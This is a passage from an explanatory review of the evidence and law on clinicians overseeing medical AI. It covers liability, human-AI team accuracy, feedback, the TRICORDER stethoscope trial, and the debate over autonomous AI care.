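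The model's explanation doesn't solve this problem, because the model generates it too, and it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. In a simulation that Ashoo cites, junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and they did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced physicians might do better, but software can meet the FDA's condition without anyone measuring whether they do.

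### Moving responsibility to the clinician

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm, in an April 2024 policy that Ashoo quotes. The Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation, but still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

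Toro-Tobon objects that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. He argues that clinicians, who already work at the limits of their time and attention, must now also detect errors in software whose workings they can't see. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval, which leaves the oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

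This objection fits the US medical boards' position better than the EU's law. Under the AI Act, human oversight is mainly for risks that remain after the developer has met its other obligations, so it doesn't excuse the developer from making the software safe. But developers may leave oversight measures to the hospital, so clinicians could still do much of the work. When a tool falls outside device law, the clinician may be the only safeguard.

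The AI Act doesn't settle who compensates an injured patient. A separate EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient harmed by defective AI may therefore be able to claim against its developer.

### How liability may distort overrides

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had potential jurors in the US read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong. They read short descriptions and didn't hear witnesses or deliberate, so a real jury might decide differently.

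A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to accept AI flags that she would otherwise dismiss. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for patients as a needless recall, she should recall a woman when the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. But if the AI's flag would make a lawsuit so much harder to defend that a miss feels 40 times as bad to her, she will recall any woman whose probability exceeds 1 in 41, or 2.4%. Women between the two thresholds will then have tests that, on average, do them more harm than good.

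A radiologist may also believe that she would be safer in court over a missed cancer if the AI had missed it too, and so read unflagged images less carefully. Fear of liability would then reduce both her wrong overrides and her corrections. If wrong overrides fell from 5% of correct outputs to 2%, and corrections from 50% of errors to 30%, joint accuracy would fall from 86.0% to 84.4% with a tool that is 80% accurate. With one that is 90% accurate, it would rise from 90.5% to 91.2%. Legal pressure to agree can therefore help patients if the tool is good enough, but the mock-jury results don't show how much radiologists change their readings in response.

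Treatment decisions may create the opposite pressure. HealthExec summarises a *JAMA* analysis of the legal risks by Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and colleagues. If the patient is harmed, a physician risks a lawsuit for following an AI's recommendation of nonstandard treatment, and also for rejecting its recommendation of standard care. Standard care is therefore usually the safest choice legally, whatever the AI recommends. A physician who always makes that choice will ignore the AI even when it correctly identifies a patient for whom standard care is wrong.

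Price and colleagues expected the law to change gradually, with courts probably accepting reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they held physicians liable for rejecting its advice. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, propose a way to assess when a validated AI tool has become so established and accessible that patients can reasonably expect a professional to consider it. After that point, ignoring the tool could count as negligence.

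### A narrower job for the clinician

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. In an interview with Michigan Law, he adds that clinicians are often unavailable as well as ineffective. An AI that can do an ophthalmologist's work is most useful where there isn't one, so requiring an ophthalmologist to check its results brings back the original shortage.

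For now, Price wants hospitals and regulators to define the human's job, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from checking its accuracy. Hospitals should then train and support clinicians for the job they are given, and monitor how well the human and the AI perform together.

According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants regulators in the longer term to evaluate AI working with minimal clinician oversight, so that it can be used in places with little medical expertise. Experts would audit random samples afterwards. The IDx-DR eye-screening trial came close to this kind of evaluation.

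One of Price's own examples shows how such an evaluation could mislead. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment. Testing it at the first hospital without clinicians would not have revealed the problem. Regulators would have to require tests at hospitals like those that will use the tool, and small hospitals may not have the staff to recheck it themselves.

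Defenders of the clinician's role reply that only a person at the bedside knows the patient and can be held to account. Tambone and colleagues develop the first point, arguing that responsible care depends on knowing what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is, and what a finding means in her circumstances. Whether a frail 88-year-old should have a biopsy, for example, depends on more than detecting cancer, which an AI may do better than a clinician. The chest X-ray experiment gives this some support, since clinical history helped radiologists more than the AI's predictions did.

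The argument is much weaker when the reviewer never meets the patient. A radiologist reading screening mammograms, or a physician checking a Utah renewal from the AI's notes, may know little that the software doesn't. The argument is also a better reason to leave clinicians the decisions that depend on the patient than to have them approve every output. Tambone and colleagues hold that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence, not just a human presence, so their view is close to Price's call for defined roles.

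Accountability gives clinicians a reason to be careful, because a medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, a penalty it cannot impose on software. But that threat can prevent only errors the doctor is able to notice. Courts and regulators can also hold hospitals and developers to account, and a developer can correct the software for every later patient.

### Oversight after launch

Both Price's proposals and the AI Act depend on someone monitoring the tool once clinicians are using it. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. If a patient is injured and the link to the AI is obvious, the FDA may receive a report. Regular reporting usually doesn't cover worse performance in one group of patients, or a tool that fits badly into a hospital's routine.

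*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live, but the review doesn't establish this, because a hospital may oversee a tool without describing how in a paper.

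Yesil's article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies. Even in a random sample of 12, finding no such mechanism would be compatible with up to 22% of all such studies reporting one. The result is a reason to ask hospitals what they do after launch, but it can't be used to estimate how many do nothing.

Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor the tools it covers on the basis of the developer's instructions. If those instructions don't include recording overrides and comparing them with later diagnoses, a hospital could comply without learning whether its clinicians catch the AI's errors.

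## What pooled studies show, and the dispute over removing the physician

Most of the studies so far tested one tool with one group of clinicians, so their results might not hold for other tools or groups. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as clinicians usually do.

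### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the pairs} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pairs were 2.3 points less accurate than whatever they were compared with.

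| Pairs compared with | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better partner, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better partner, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

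One experiment in the review used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, hardly better than guessing. With the AI they were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. The joint-accuracy formula implies that they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI.

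The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular tool. The comparison with the better partner is also slightly biased against the pairs, because the better partner is chosen after the scores are known. If people and AI were equally accurate and the experimenters tested 30 people alone, this would make the benchmark about 0.07 standard deviations too high on average. That might explain part of the −0.23, but not the −0.54. A hospital has a harder task, because it has to predict which partner will do better on its own patients.

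Little of this evidence is medical. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), 20 or more of the 106 experiments were medical. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few can have involved large language models. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, which would move more of medicine into the last row of the table. Nobody knows whether the loss in that row would stay the same size.

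### Clinical studies by themselves

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 52 clinical studies. AI improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI pairs rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract Fitton (2025) posted in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. The Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports a gain of seven percentage points over clinicians working alone.

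Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. This is consistent with the result of the trial of the chatbot designed to disagree. The advantage may not hold when the tool fails, although judging the case first did not protect against a failing tool in the heart-sound experiment.

Liu and colleagues also report that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found the same pattern, but not consistently. The pattern didn't hold among the radiologists who used CheXpert, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its junior clinicians are the right people to have the tool.

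Far fewer studies of language models are available to pool. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies, with only two for each of their main accuracy measures. Physicians' combined diagnosis and management scores were 4.9 percentage points higher with a language model (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12).

Wang and colleagues almost certainly pooled the two GPT-4 trials described earlier, which found gains of 2 and 6.5 points, so their result is not independent support for those trials. A standard random-effects average of the two trials gives exactly the same estimate and interval. Wang and colleagues would expect the next study's result to fall between −32 and +41 points, a range that rules out very little. They also found that AI improved the quality of clinical documentation, but factual error rates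 remained at about 26% to 36%.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

People may use AI badly in experiments because they never find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's result. Typically, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included any condition with feedback.

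The table gives the pairs' performance relative to the better partner, again as *g*, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations seem to help only when people can check them against the correct answer. For example, an AI might flag a scan and point to a bright patch near the edge. A reader who gets the diagnosis after each case can learn to dismiss such patches as usually harmless. Without the diagnosis, she knows only that the explanation sounds reasonable, and she may trust the AI more without good reason. Jackson and colleagues also report that explanations can lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

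Giving people feedback is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is weak. The +0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in some other way. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had considered, and the effect had the same direction each time. They still call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

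Clinicians also get poor feedback. A radiologist who recalls a woman can learn within weeks whether she had cancer. If the radiologist clears her, an interval cancer may take two years to appear, and someone else will diagnose it. The radiologist therefore learns a lot about the AI's false alarms but little about the cancers that both of them missed. Practice on stored cases with known diagnoses would avoid this problem.

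### What researchers rarely measure

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025, about 86% of which reported positive results. They warn against treating the 86% as a measure of effectiveness, because "positive" could mean that the tool improved accuracy, that it saved time or simply that users liked it.

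Most of these studies also used an easier test, comparing clinicians with AI to clinicians without it. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show whether the clinician improved on the software. The easier test largely explains how 86% of the literature can be positive when the average human-AI pair in Vaccaro's analysis did worse than the better of the two alone.

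Four of 26 studies on treatment decisions measured patient outcomes. Fifty-seven of the 140 studies measured trust, mostly with questionnaires, and only six checked whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's accuracy. Papers often discussed accountability and safety but seldom tested them, and none systematically followed clinicians over time to look for deskilling. Strong and colleagues add that time savings can be misleading because researchers often don't count the extra work of checking outputs, settling disagreements and documenting the reasons.

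Only 11 of the studies were designed to examine how a tool performs in routine use, where clinicians can choose not to use it.

### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

In the TRICORDER trial, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, 2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes and training or to carry on as before. The stethoscope records heart sounds and an electrical trace for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease.

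Practices with the stethoscope diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of practices without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit. The 972 clinicians who tried it made only 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. By 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it rarely, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

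In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Kelshiker blaming extra steps and poor links to electronic records. Pillay writes in *The algorithm is not enough* that clinicians had to enter results by hand and ranked better integration above being paid to use the device. False alarms can't have helped, since about two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure didn't have it.

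A tool's benefit can disappear if clinicians use it less, even if it works well each time. If a device finds one extra case per 200 examinations, a practice that uses it on 1,000 patients a year will find about five extra cases. If the practice uses it for only 100 examinations a year, it will find no extra cases in most years.

The trial's investigators favour this explanation. They point out that patients examined with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis as similar patients who were not. But doctors chose whom to examine, and presumably chose patients whose hearts they were already worried about. Matching patients on their records can't fully remove that difference. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, stresses that only the comparison between whole groups of practices is randomized.

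That comparison also limits how much the stethoscope can have helped. The practices that had it recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure. At the upper end of the confidence interval, a 2% increase, the stethoscope would have added about 26 of them, or one for every 490 examinations. Low use is therefore probably only part of the reason the trial showed no benefit. The trial could still have missed a benefit because it counted all types of heart failure, while the algorithm is designed to detect only weak pumping, and because it counted a case diagnosed a few months early the same as one diagnosed late in the year.

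### The case for leaving the physician out

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They answer that it probably will for cognitive work, by which they mean taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that by 2030 AI will be ready to do some of this work without a physician.

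Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the evidence that AI already outperforms physicians working alone:

| AI system | Task | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Google's AMIE | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
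| A voice-based AI | Median time to the best insulin dose, real patients | 15 days | More than 56 days |

The insulin result is the most persuasive because it comes from a randomized trial with real patients, but the AI may have done better partly because it was available more often than doctor's appointments were. Another example, a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, is less impressive because those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

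Emanuel and colleagues then argue that once AI is consistently better, a physician who corrects it will usually make it worse. They cite Vaccaro's and Liu's analyses and the first GPT-4 trial, in which the model alone outscored physicians who used it. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, which appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. Finally, they expect physicians' own skills to decline with AI use, citing colonoscopy, where the evidence is mixed.

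They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better, and that language models can still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. They also exempt radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of the four authors would gain commercially if the paper's argument is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

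They treat older studies inconsistently. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used outdated versions of ChatGPT, but they rely on Vaccaro's analysis, whose experiments are just as dated. One could defend this by saying that models have improved but the way people use advice has not. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that how people use advice may depend on whether they get feedback.

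A bigger gap in the argument is that a person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results. She only has to be right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrides it. The doctors who assessed ovarian tumours, for example, did better than the model on its low-confidence cases. People also make different mistakes from AI, so combining separate diagnoses from each can work better than asking people to review the AI's output. An international team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that such combinations gave the most accurate diagnoses, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

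For example, suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and each of two doctors in 85%, and that their errors are unrelated. A majority vote of the three would be right in 95% of cases. The gain would be smaller in practice because the AI and the doctors would tend to get the same hard cases wrong, and the vote would take two doctors' time for every patient. Still, clinicians' opinions may be useful even though clinicians have a poor record when they have the last word.

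John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the cited studies were simulations without blinding, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He also points to a 2026 study in Nature in which most patients couldn't describe their problem to a language model well enough to benefit from the information it could provide. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four. That is a fair defence of his forecast, but it isn't a reason to remove physicians now.

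Ranji's objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* seems the hardest to answer with current evidence. Nearly all of these studies measure steps in care, such as reaching a diagnosis or following a guideline, and decades of research on healthcare quality have shown that better steps don't always produce healthier patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, where AI improved recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

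### Who decides, and who answers for it

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in an Annals of Internal Medicine commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), that clinicians must keep treatment decisions. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they want that choice made by someone who will answer for the result and may have to face the patient again. Parsons reports no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

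Much of this is compatible with Emanuel's forecast. A trial could randomly assign patients to AI alone or to a physician with AI, then follow their health to learn which leads to fewer diagnostic errors. The result would not settle who should be responsible for a decision. Even if AI alone made ten fewer errors per 1,000 patients, someone could accept the ten extra errors to keep a human responsible when a frail patient is considering surgery, but not when a clinic is grading retinal photographs.

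The two questions are harder to separate when researchers score treatment decisions. Emanuel and colleagues list prescribing that follows guidelines among the tasks that AI does better. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", because trials exclude many of the patients whom doctors treat. Counting every departure from a guideline as an error will favour the software, even when those departures helped patients. Tracking patients' health would show which departures helped, but it would be less useful where patients want different things, such as a longer life or fewer days in hospital.

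Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician truly owns a decision only if they still reason about it. By that standard, a physician who approves hundreds of outputs a day while barely looking at them isn't accountable in any useful sense, so their argument gives little support to requiring a physician's signature on every output. The American Medical Association's Whyte insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", but the association has also published a framework that doesn't aim to preserve every task doctors now perform, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

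UpDoc, software that the FDA cleared in 2025, already divides the work this way. The clinician sets a diabetic patient's targets and limits, and the software either recommends insulin doses within them or withholds advice and tells the patient to seek help. The clinician doesn't have to approve each dose. Hindustan Times describes the product as having limited autonomy.

If no clinician is involved, someone else has to be responsible. In a separate JAMA article, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. A regulator could then suspend a system that harmed patients.
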